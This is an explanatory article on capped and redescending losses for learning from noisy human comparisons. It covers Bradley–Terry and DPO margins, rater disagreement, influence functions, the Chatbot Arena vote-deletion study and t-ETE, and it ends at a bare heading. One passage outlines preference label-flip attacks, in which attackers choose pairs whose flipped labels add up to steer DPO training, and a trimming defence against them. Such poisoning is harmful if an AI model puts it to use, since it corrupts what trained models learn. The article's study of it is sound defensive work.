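# Capping the loss when learning from noisy human comparisons

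## How do models learn from human comparisons, and why are some judgements wrong?

Learning from comparisons is a machine learning method for modelling judgements that people find hard to put into numbers. Raters say which of two options they prefer, or which of two things is more like a third, and a computer fits a model to their answers. Psychologists use the method to map perceived similarity, and developers of large language models use it to make responses more helpful. Some of the answers are wrong, and some contradict others. How much they distort the model depends on the loss, the formula that scores each mismatch between the model's prediction and a rater's answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total of these scores. Under the standard formula, the score for a single answer can grow without limit. A capped (or bounded) loss keeps each score below a fixed value, which limits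 how much one bad judgement can add to the total.

### From a choice to a loss

A comparison judgement is a rater's choice between two options. In a pairwise comparison, the rater decides whether A is better than B. In a triplet comparison, the rater decides whether object i is more like j or more like k. Van der Maaten and Weinberger argued in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding* (2012) that numerical ratings are less informative than they look, because people use different internal scales and do not always apply their own consistently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, raters scored items one at a time and also compared them in pairs. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs, with rank correlations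 of 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for individual scores.

To learn from such choices, the model gives every option a score. The margin, z, is the score of the option the rater chose minus the score of the other, so it is negative when model and rater disagree. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into the probability p of the rater's choice:

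p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or σ(z) for short.

The logistic loss is −log p. Suppose A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. If the rater chooses A, the margin is 1.5, p is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the rater chooses B, the margin is −1.5, p is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. At a margin of −10 the loss is 10, and it grows by about one for each further unit the margin falls. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise the total loss over all judgements. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score does not change the loss.

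The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that raters sometimes choose the option with the lower score, and that they do so most often when the scores are close. When A scores 1.5 higher than B, the formula predicts that 18 raters in 100 will choose B.

### Placing objects in a space

Triplets serve to build an embedding, a set of points, one for each object, whose distances reflect perceived similarity. Van der Maaten and Weinberger's method, stochastic triplet embedding, gives the judgement "i is more like j than like k" the probability

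p = exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖²) / [exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖²) + exp(−‖y_i − y_k‖²)],

where y_i, y_j and y_k are the positions of the three points. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives σ(z), with z = ‖y_i − y_k‖² − ‖y_i − y_j‖². So this is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is the squared distance with a minus sign. Training pulls j towards i and pushes k away. A variant, t-STE, replaces the exponential with a function that falls off more slowly, and similar objects then go on drawing together even after the embedding satisfies the triplet.

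Large datasets of such comparisons now exist. For THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object, crowd workers look at three pictures, i, j and k, and pick the odd one out. Picking k implies two triplets, that i is more like j than like k and that j is more like i than like k. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used 1.46 million of these responses from 5,301 workers, and *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) used 4.7 million.

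### Training language models on pairs

For a language model, the options are two responses to the same prompt. A reward model is a network that learns from raters' choices to score responses. Its margin is r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), where x is the prompt and r is the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from a reference version of itself.

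Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Under the penalty, the best possible policy (the language model regarded as a rule for choosing responses) has a known form: the probability π(y|x) of response y equals the reference probability π_ref(y|x), multiplied by e^(r(x,y)/β) and divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

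r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The constant is very hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a scaled difference of log-probability ratios:

z = β { log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] }.

A DPO margin measures how far the language model has moved from its reference version toward the rater's choice. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and p is 0.53.

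*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of training as binary classification, where the rater's choice is the label and the sign of the margin is the model's prediction. Other classification losses, including capped ones, can therefore replace the logistic loss.

### Where bad and conflicting judgements come from

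A flipped label is a judgement recorded the opposite way from how it should have been. Deciding which labels are flipped is difficult because only some conflicts between judgements involve a mistake.

Raters sometimes choose the wrong response by mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, and the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' reading and found that they tended to skip the later part of a response, although reading less was not associated with more disagreement in that dataset.

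Other conflicts arise because raters apply different criteria. Van der Maaten and Weinberger imagine listeners who group Michael Jackson with 2Pac because both are dead, whereas most people would group by genre. Their real music data came from a web survey in which 1,032 users supplied 22,310 triplets. Removing inconsistent triplets left 9,107, so about three in five judgements were discarded, and surely not all of those were careless. Raters of language models can likewise interpret the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable.

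*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much of this disagreement is error. It sorts by hand the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some raters miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or vague prompts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues against discarding such disagreement because it carries information about the plurality of human values, but concedes that it is still hard to tell apart from annotation error in practice.

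Near-ties produce disagreement even among people who judge by the same criterion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted that similar outputs have no unambiguous right answer, and that raters who understand the task alike and try to be consistent still disagree. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this effect in a simulation. They used a large reward model in place of human taste and drew 300,000 labels from an exact Bradley–Terry model of its scores. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless order, in which the higher-scoring response always wins. The rate would be the same if every pair had a margin of about 0.68. None of these differences came from carelessness or dishonesty, and the logistic loss is the maximum-likelihood loss for this kind of data, so a high rate of "wrong" labels does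 not by itself justify another loss.

Sometimes a rater has hardly any preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer from someone who holds no view a "non-attitude", a term from survey research, and distinguish it both from preferences constructed on the spot and from genuine disagreement. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If non-attitudes were pure coin flips, removing the people who give them would leave the averages roughly unchanged.

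That result points to systematic bias, which more data will not average out. Raters may favour long or flattering responses, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's condition during the work also shifts the labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) explains in its taxonomy of disagreement that a model can learn systematic variation as structure. For example, a model can learn to prefer long responses if raters consistently favour them.

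Some false labels are deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who select a small subset of pairs and flip their labels to steer training towards a policy they choose.

Finally, a correct judgement can look wrong because the model is too simple to satisfy it. *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking* (Amid, Vlassis and Warmuth, 2016) gives the example of points on a circle that an embedding must place on a line. Suppose the hours on a clock face are placed on a line in order from 1 to 12, one unit apart. The judgement "12 is nearer to 1 than to 6" is correct on the clock, but on the line 12 is eleven units from 1 and six from 6. Its margin in stochastic triplet embedding is 36 − 121 = −85, and its logistic loss is 85. Cutting the circle at a different point would separate another pair of neighbours instead.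 The loss alone cannot distinguish a correct judgement like this one from a careless mistake.

### How often raters agree

Some studies report agreement as a percentage, with 50% expected from guessing between two options. Others use a kappa coefficient, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more than small ones. For years the usual reference points were two OpenAI studies, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Newer figures cover more kinds of data. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared paid crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia care. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to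 five judgements for each of about 40,000 pairs.

| Source | Who and what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68.0% chose the same side |
| Jha | Two experts on one MultiPref pair | 50.1% gave different labels |
| Jha | Expert and crowd verdicts, each unanimous | 23.6% differed, 9.2% named opposite winners |
| Zhang and colleagues | All raters, MultiPref | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
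| Zhang and colleagues | All raters, HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Dementia-care responses | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries in the training data | 72% agreement between raters |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% agreement |

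The outlier at 0.890 is high largely because of how the data were prepared. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements that agreed best, then dropped the pairs where even those three differed widely. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how often people agree.

The 68.0% rate at which raters repeated their own earlier choices is perhaps the most instructive number, because differences in taste between raters cannot explain the reversals. It comes from ten people and 75 repeated comparisons. Raters repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first recorded as "much better" and 58.6% of those recorded as "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected from a coin flip. Low consistency is still compatible with a real, if moderate, preference, because a rater who favours one response four times in five, independently on each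 occasion, would repeat a choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Near-ties don't explain all the disagreement either. Jha grouped the MultiPref pairs by the quality gap between the two language models that wrote the responses. Expert and crowd majorities disagreed about equally often in every group, from 48.1% to 51.4% of the time. This is only an indirect test, because a strong model can write a weak response.

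Disagreement between people limits how well any model can predict triplet answers. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) measured this limit on 614 THINGS triplets with at least 20 answers each. On average, 67.3% of the answers to a triplet matched the most popular one, so a model that always picks the majority's answer would still miss about a third of individual responses. Guessing among the three objects would get 33.3% right. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a three-dimensional embedding of 30 words predicted 75% of held-out triplets, the same as the average agreement between people.

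### How theory describes the noise

The simplest way to describe wrong labels is random flipping, in which every label has the same chance ε, the noise rate, of being reversed. A choice that raters would make with probability p then appears in the data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε at 0.1, a choice that 95% of raters would make appears 86% of the time, and even a unanimous one appears only 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry already allows for raters wavering, but they waver less as the margin grows, whereas random flips affect lopsided pairs as often as close ones. Nishimori and colleagues also allow one-sided noise, with separate rates for the two directions, and mention a rater who always favours GPT-4's response over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality.

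A more realistic description lets the flip probability depend on the pair. Pan and colleagues write it as ρ(x), the chance that the recorded feedback on item x is wrong, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes it depend on the content of the two responses and the relation between them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates flips that fall mostly on close comparisons by dividing the margin by a constant before applying σ. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the data as a mixture in which most labels follow the true preference and a fixed share follows some bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Flips of close pairs do limited harm because either choice is nearly right, but a bias can reverse pairs in which one response is plainly better.

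Adversarial flips can be described without probability. An attacker can reverse up to a maximum number of labels, called the budget, and chooses the ones that do the most damage. Guarantees against random flips do not automatically apply here, because the attacker's choice of pairs may depend on everything the attacker knows about the training.

Nobody observes ε directly in real data. Pan and colleagues estimated it with Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, and got values between 1.4% and 47.8% across public datasets. Their estimate for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, was 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) counted about a quarter of that dataset's labels as wrong. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), people re-judged 100 random pairs from it and disagreed with 33 of the labels. These methods count a label as wrong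 when a model or a second group of people disagrees with it, so the estimates include near-ties and differences of taste as well as real mistakes.

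## How can a few bad judgements outweigh many good ones?

The noise rate alone does not determine how much damage flipped labels do. Suppose 1% of 1,000 comparisons, or ten, have flipped labels. A model fits the 990 correct ones with a margin of +6, so it gives each recorded choice a probability of 99.75%. The model is just as confident about the other ten, but their recorded labels contradict it, so their margin is −6.

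Under the logistic loss, each correct judgement has a loss of 0.0025 and each flipped one has a loss of 6.0025. The 990 correct judgements add up to 2.45 and the ten flipped ones to 60.02, so 1% of the data accounts for 96% of the total loss. This doesn't mean the ten have 96% of the influence on the model, because training depends on the slope of the loss, and the height of a curve is a poor guide to its slope.

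### Loss, gradient weight and influence

The gradient weight is the size of that slope, and it determines how strongly one judgement affects the model. For the logistic loss it equals 1 − p. This is 0.0025 at a margin of +6 and 0.9975 at −6, so the 990 correct judgements have a total weight of about 2.4 and the ten flipped ones about 10. If all of them act on the same margin, the two groups push it in opposite directions, with a net push of 7.5 in the direction of the flipped judgements. One judgement at −6 offsets 403 judgements at +6 (the ratio is e⁶). At margins of ±2, it would offset only seven.

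The imbalance comes more from the good judgements losing weight than from the bad ones gaining it. Moving a flipped judgement from −6 to −60 multiplies its loss by ten but raises its weight only from 0.9975 to 1. The correct judgements, meanwhile, have almost no weight left because the model already agrees with them. Earlier in training, with the 990 correct judgements at +1 and the ten flipped ones at −1, the summed weights would be 266 and 7, so the ten hardly matter then, even though they can dominate near the end.

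A gradient has a direction as well as a size. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, write the DPO gradient as the weight 1 − p multiplied by a vector that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The pair of responses determines which parameters change, and how strongly they change depends on the margin.

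A judgement's influence is how far it moves the fitted parameters once the effect of all the other judgements is taken into account. Two judgements with the same weight can differ enormously in influence. A judgement has little influence if hundreds of others constrain the same parameters, but it can determine the result if none do.

### What happens as the disagreement grows

Losses fall into three classes, depending on whether their gradient weight keeps growing, levels off, or returns to zero as the margin becomes more negative.

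| Loss | Formula | Weight at −1 | Weight at −6 | Weight at −12 | As z falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 4 | 14 | 26 | Grows |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 2.7 | 403 | 162,755 | Grows |
| Logistic | −log p | 0.73 | 0.998 | 1.000 | Levels off |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Levels off |
| Sigmoid | 1 − p | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | Returns to zero |

The exponential loss is by far the most vulnerable to flipped judgements. Under it, the ten flipped judgements in the example would have a total weight of about 4,034, against 2.5 for the 990 correct ones. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, gives a flipped judgement the same weight at a margin of −12 as at −1, but it gives correct judgements no weight once their margin exceeds 1. The 990 correct judgements, at +6, would not counteract the flipped ones until their own margins had fallen to 1.

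The logistic loss belongs in the middle class even though it has no upper limit. A single judgement can add any amount to the total loss, but its weight never exceeds 1. However, that weight stays near 1 no matter how implausible the judgement becomes. Fujisawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for DPO, which they classify as bounded but not redescending. As the model's reward for the wrongly rejected response grows, the influence of the flipped pair approaches a nonzero constant.

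A redescending loss, such as the sigmoid loss in the last row, gives almost no influence to a judgement that is wildly implausible under the model. Any smooth loss that flattens out towards a cap must redescend, but some losses redescend without a cap. For example, log(1 − log p) rises without limit as p approaches zero, but so slowly that its slope still shrinks to zero. No convex loss that penalises disagreement can redescend, because convexity means that the slope cannot get shallower as z falls. This limitation also underlies a theorem on convex losses and random flips.

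### What the mean and the median teach

Statisticians faced the same problem with measurements long before anyone trained language models on comparisons. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, judged that datasets usually contain 5–10% wrong values, and illustrated the effect of a stray value with a classic experiment on two sleeping drugs. Of the ten differences in extra hours of sleep, nine were between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth was 4.6. The mean of all ten is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean falls to 1.24. If someone had misplaced the decimal point and written 46, the mean would have been 5.72, but the median would still have been 1.30.

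The influence function makes this sensitivity precise. Let T(F) be the estimate that a method produces from a distribution of data F. Mix in a small share t of data that all have the value x, and divide the change in the estimate by t:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + t·δ_x) − T(F)] / t,

where δ_x stands for data concentrated entirely at x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes this as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, works it out for data from a standard normal distribution. For the mean, *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* gives IF(x) = x, which has no limit. For the median it gives √(π/2), or about 1.25, with the sign of x. If 1% of the data sits at 100, the mean moves by 1 and the median by only about 0.0125.

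The difference comes from the losses the two estimates minimise. The lecture notes show that, for a family of estimates defined by minimising a loss, a data point's influence is proportional to the slope of the loss at that point. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the slope of a square grows with distance. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, and the slope of an absolute distance has the same size everywhere. Peter Huber introduced this family in 1964, along with a compromise that treats nearby points as the mean does and distant ones as the median does.

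Hampel wanted the slope to fall again far from the centre. He measured distance in units of the median distance of the data from their own median, which is 0.4 hours for the sleep data. In one of his versions, the slope rises up to 2.5 units from the centre, stays constant until 4.5, then falls in a straight line to zero at 9.5. The value 4.6 lies about eight units out, so its pull on the estimate is only a quarter of the maximum, and the estimate is 1.29. In a large Princeton simulation study of about 70 estimators, descending ones like this did better than Huber's type when the data might contain very distant errors.

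A second measure, the breakdown point, is the fraction of gross errors an estimate can tolerate before it becomes completely unreliable. It is one half for the median but zero for the mean, because a single extreme enough value can move the mean by any amount. The influence function can't be used to find the breakdown point, because it describes only the effect of a very small amount of contamination.

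That restriction matters for comparisons too. Suppose raters' votes on a single pair give a fitted margin of 6. For the logistic loss, the influence function of a contrary vote on that margin is −(1 + e⁶), or about −404. Adding contrary votes until they make up 0.1% of the total should therefore lower the margin by 0.40, and the actual fall is 0.34. At 1%, the predicted fall is 4.0, but the actual fall is 1.6. The first contrary votes lower the margin most because the other votes pull it up more strongly as it shrinks.

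The analogy with measurements is imperfect, because the 4.6 stands out in the sleep data before anyone fits a model, whereas a comparison has only two possible answers, so no judgement is extreme in itself. A judgement becomes extreme only when a model assigns it a very negative margin, and the model may be wrong. When the clock face was flattened onto a line, for example, a correct judgement had a margin of −85.

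### A flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount

For the logistic loss, the cost of a flip has an exact and surprisingly simple form. Write the loss as ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Flipping the label reverses the sign of the margin, so the loss becomes

ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log[e^z(1 + e^(−z))] = z + ℓ(z).

The flip therefore changes the loss by exactly z, from 0.0025 to 6.0025 in the example. Because this change grows one-for-one with z, the flip changes the pull on the margin by exactly 1, whether the model was nearly indifferent or almost certain. A correct judgement pulls the margin up with weight 1 − p, and the flipped judgement pulls it down with weight p, so the total change is (1 − p) + p = 1.

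If all 1,000 judgements at a margin of +6 were labelled correctly, their total upward pull would be 2.5. Flipping ten labels changes the total by ten, leaving a net downward pull of 7.5. At a margin of +1, flipping ten labels also changes the total by ten, but this only reduces the upward pull from 269 to 259.

If the score is a linear function of the parameters, this result extends to the whole gradient. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* restates it, with credit to earlier work on attacks, for log-linear DPO, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. If v is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, flipping the label adds the vector βv to that pair's gradient, whatever the parameter values. In a neural network, the gradient of the margin with respect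 to the parameters changes during training, so the shift is no longer fixed. It still does not shrink merely because the model assigns the label a low probability.

An attacker can use this to calculate the size of each flip's effect, β‖v‖, before training, and to look for flips whose shifts point the same way and add up. A defender can calculate the same sizes, so the paper's defence is to trim the pairs with the largest ones.

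### When the majority still wins

None of this means that a few bad labels always spoil a logistic fit. Suppose all 1,000 judgements in the example are votes on one pair, A against B, and the model is free to choose the margin between them. A margin of +6 is then too confident, because it predicts about 2.5 contrary votes in 1,000 and the data contain ten. Training lowers the margin until the two sides balance:

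990(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 0.99 and z = log 99 ≈ 4.6.

The model has recovered the vote share exactly. It still ranks A above B, and its only error is that it expects 99% agreement where correct labels would have been unanimous. Yet the ten contrary votes make up 82% of the total loss, so their share of the loss is a poor measure of the harm they do.

If the 1,000 judgements instead concern 1,000 unrelated pairs, each with its own free scores, the ten flipped labels corrupt only the scores of their own pairs. They can do serious harm beyond those pairs only when many pairs share parameters, and the harm is worst when the flipped pairs are unusual.

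In a small example, a reward model gives a response w₁ points if it is accurate and w₂ more if it contains a table. Each pair has one accurate and one inaccurate response. In 990 pairs, neither response has a table, and the raters choose the accurate one. In the other ten, only the inaccurate response has a table, and the flipped label favours it. With w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 0, the margins are +6 for the 990 pairs and −6 for the ten, as before. Raising w₂ to 12 raises the ten flipped margins to +6, leaves the others unchanged, and reduces the total loss from 62.5 to 2.5.

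The model now prefers an inaccurate response with a table to an accurate one without it. No judgement in the data has a large loss any more, so a search for badly fitted labels would find none. The 990 correct judgements could not prevent this because they contained no information about tables. If another 40 pairs had involved tables and been labelled correctly, ten of the 50 judgements about tables would have been wrong, and the noise rate that mattered would have been 20%, not 1%. Capping the loss would not preserve the original fit either, since any loss that rewards agreement is lower after the change.

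The two responses in a flipped pair can also differ by an unusually large amount. Suppose a model has a single parameter, a weight on length, and raters in 990 pairs prefer the response that is one sentence longer. Ten flipped labels favour the shorter response in pairs that differ by 100 sentences. When the weight is zero, each pair's gradient is half its length difference, so each of the ten moves the weight 100 times as far as each of the 990. The upward pull from the 990 totals 495, and the downward pull from the ten totals 500. The best logistic fit has a weight just below zero, so the ten flipped labels cancel the effect of the other 990.

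Hampel noted the same thing about fitting lines and planes to data. A data point's total influence depends on its position and on how badly the model fits it. A limit on the gradient weight controls only the effect of the poor fit.

### Two votes in 57,477

Public rankings of language models provide a real-world test of how much a few judgements can matter. On Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous responses to their prompt and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each language model a single score, which is used for all of its matches. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the leader.

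Trying every combination is out of the question. For 57 votes out of about 57,000 there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ possible sets. Huang and colleagues used influence functions to find a promising set instead. For vote n, let x_n be a list with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other model. The effect of giving that vote slightly more weight is approximately

H⁻¹ x_n (1 − p_n), with H = Σ p_m(1 − p_m) x_m x_mᵀ,

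where the sum runs over all votes and one model's score stays fixed at zero. The factor 1 − p_n is the gradient weight. The matrix H measures how firmly the votes as a whole hold the scores in place, so its inverse turns a push into a movement.

The method calculates how much each vote contributes to the gap between the leader and its closest rival, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the model. The refit is exact, so a reported change of leader is real. The search can still miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would change the leader, particularly when several votes matter only in combination.

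| Data | Who judged | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
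| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes involved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, and the paper contradicts itself about which model led before the votes were deleted. Its record of the votes shows that GPT-4-0125-preview lost both matches. Deleting a model's losses can only raise its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second place, past GPT-4-1106-preview.

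Both defeats were upsets, one against StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, and the other against Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd in the main text and 22nd in an appendix. One prompt was a question about how to make Python classes that others can install, and the other was a request for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.1, compare the responses. It chose GPT-4's both times and rated the difference as easy to see. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggested that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or honestly not known which response was better.

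The logistic loss gives its highest weights to upsets like these. A defeat by a far weaker model has a gradient weight close to 1, compared with one half for a defeat by an equally strong rival. That difference is only a factor of two, so it cannot explain on its own why two votes in 57,477 were enough.

The main reason is that the leaders' scores were almost equal. Changing the top model took 38 deletions after Huang and colleagues removed every match involving one of the two leaders, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place. The basketball results also support this, because they contain no misclicks and yet 17 of 109,892 games decided which team came first. ICML's 2026 keynote abstract of the same title says more generally that the sensitivity depends on the ratio of signal to noise, does not disappear as data accumulate, and is not determined by whether the statistical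 model is wrong.

The deletions were also the most damaging the method could find, which is a much harsher test than ordinary carelessness. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in the other eight datasets it never changed. Reporting uncertainty helps only somewhat. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place, and deleting 29 votes changed which models were in first place.

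MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was far more robust, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because of its expert judges and curated prompts. That is plausible, but MT-bench compares only six models, so the effect of the judges and prompts is hard to separate from other differences. Its rankings also took more deletions to change than most of the others when a language model did the judging, which suggests that the experts are at most part of the explanation.

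Huang and colleagues did not refit any of these rankings with a capped loss. A redescending loss would presumably give the two upsets less weight, because they were so unlikely under the fitted model. But the two leaders are so close that changing the loss could itself reorder them, and first place might then depend on a different handful of votes.

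## How does capping the loss work?

Amid and colleagues cap the loss by passing it through a logarithm that levels off. Their 2016 triplet method, t-Exponential Triplet Embedding (t-ETE), combines this logarithm with an exponential that decays slowly. The two functions protect the fit in different ways.

### A logarithm with a ceiling

The logarithm comes from statistical physics and has an extra parameter t, the temperature:

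log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t).

As t approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary natural logarithm. The subscript is not a base, so log_2 here has nothing to do with powers of two. For t above 1, the formula rearranges to

log_t(x) = (1 − 1/x^(t−1))/(t − 1).

As x grows, 1/x^(t−1) shrinks to zero and the value approaches 1/(t − 1). That ceiling is 10 at t = 1.1, 2 at t = 1.5 and 1 at t = 2.

t-ETE starts from a loss ℓ that can take any value from zero upwards and replaces it with log_t(1 + ℓ). Adding 1 keeps a loss of zero at zero.

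| Original loss ℓ | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary logarithm, at t = 1, compresses a loss of a million to less than 14. But it has no ceiling, because every doubling of 1 + ℓ adds another 0.69, however large the loss already is. At t = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at t = 1.5 it adds 71% as much. Because these additions shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, and that sum is the ceiling.

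### From distances to a triplet loss

For the judgement "i is more like j than like k", let a be the distance from i to j in the embedding and b the distance from i to k. The judgement asks for a to be smaller than b. To turn distances into similarities, t-ETE uses the inverse of the generalised logarithm, with its own temperature t′:

exp_t′(x) = [1 + (1 − t′)x]^(1/(1−t′)),

where a negative bracket counts as zero. The similarity of two objects at distance d is exp_t′(−d²). At t′ = 1 this is e^(−d²), and at t′ = 2 it is 1/(1 + d²). Two objects three units apart have a similarity of 0.0001 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second, which is why statisticians call the second heavy-tailed.

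The triplet's loss, before any capping, is the wrong similarity divided by the right one:

ℓ = exp_t′(−b²)/exp_t′(−a²).

At t′ = 1, ℓ equals e^(a²−b²), or e^(−z) where z = b² − a² is the margin. For the correct clock-face judgement with a margin of −85, ℓ is e⁸⁵, or about 8 × 10³⁶. The t = 1 transformation reduces that to 85, and the t = 2 transformation reduces it to just under 1.

The transformation also changes the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of log_t(1 + ℓ) is the gradient of ℓ multiplied by 1/(1 + ℓ)^t. Amid and colleagues call this multiplier a forgetting factor, because it damps the triplets that the embedding violates most. There is a forgetting factor at t = 1 too, but it isn't strong enough. When ℓ is e^(−z), its own slope in the margin has size ℓ, so the gradient weight is

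ℓ/(1 + ℓ)^t.

As ℓ grows, this tends to 1 when t = 1, because the damping only just cancels the growth of ℓ. For any t above 1, it tends to 0.

### The methods before t-ETE

Generalised non-metric multidimensional scaling (GNMDS, 2007) requires b² to exceed a² by at least 1 and charges for any shortfall in proportion. This is the hinge loss applied to triplets. Crowd Kernel Learning (CKL, 2011) uses −log p with

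p = (b² + μ)/(a² + b² + 2μ),

where μ is a small constant. Van der Maaten and Weinberger objected that CKL's gradient is large only for strongly violated triplets, which are probably the ones that contradict the consensus. They proposed stochastic triplet embedding (STE) and its heavy-tailed variant t-STE in response.

Wilber, Kwak and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Concept Embeddings with Combined Human-Machine Expertise* that CKL and t-STE coincide for certain parameter choices. Setting μ to 1 in CKL's probability gives (1 + b²)/(2 + a² + b²), which is t-STE's probability with one degree of freedom. In practice, the two methods therefore differ in the size of μ and in CKL's requirement that every point lie at distance 1 from the origin.

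Neither STE (t = 1 and t′ = 1 in t-ETE's notation) nor this version of t-STE (t = 1 and t′ = 2) caps the loss.

### Heavy tails and caps

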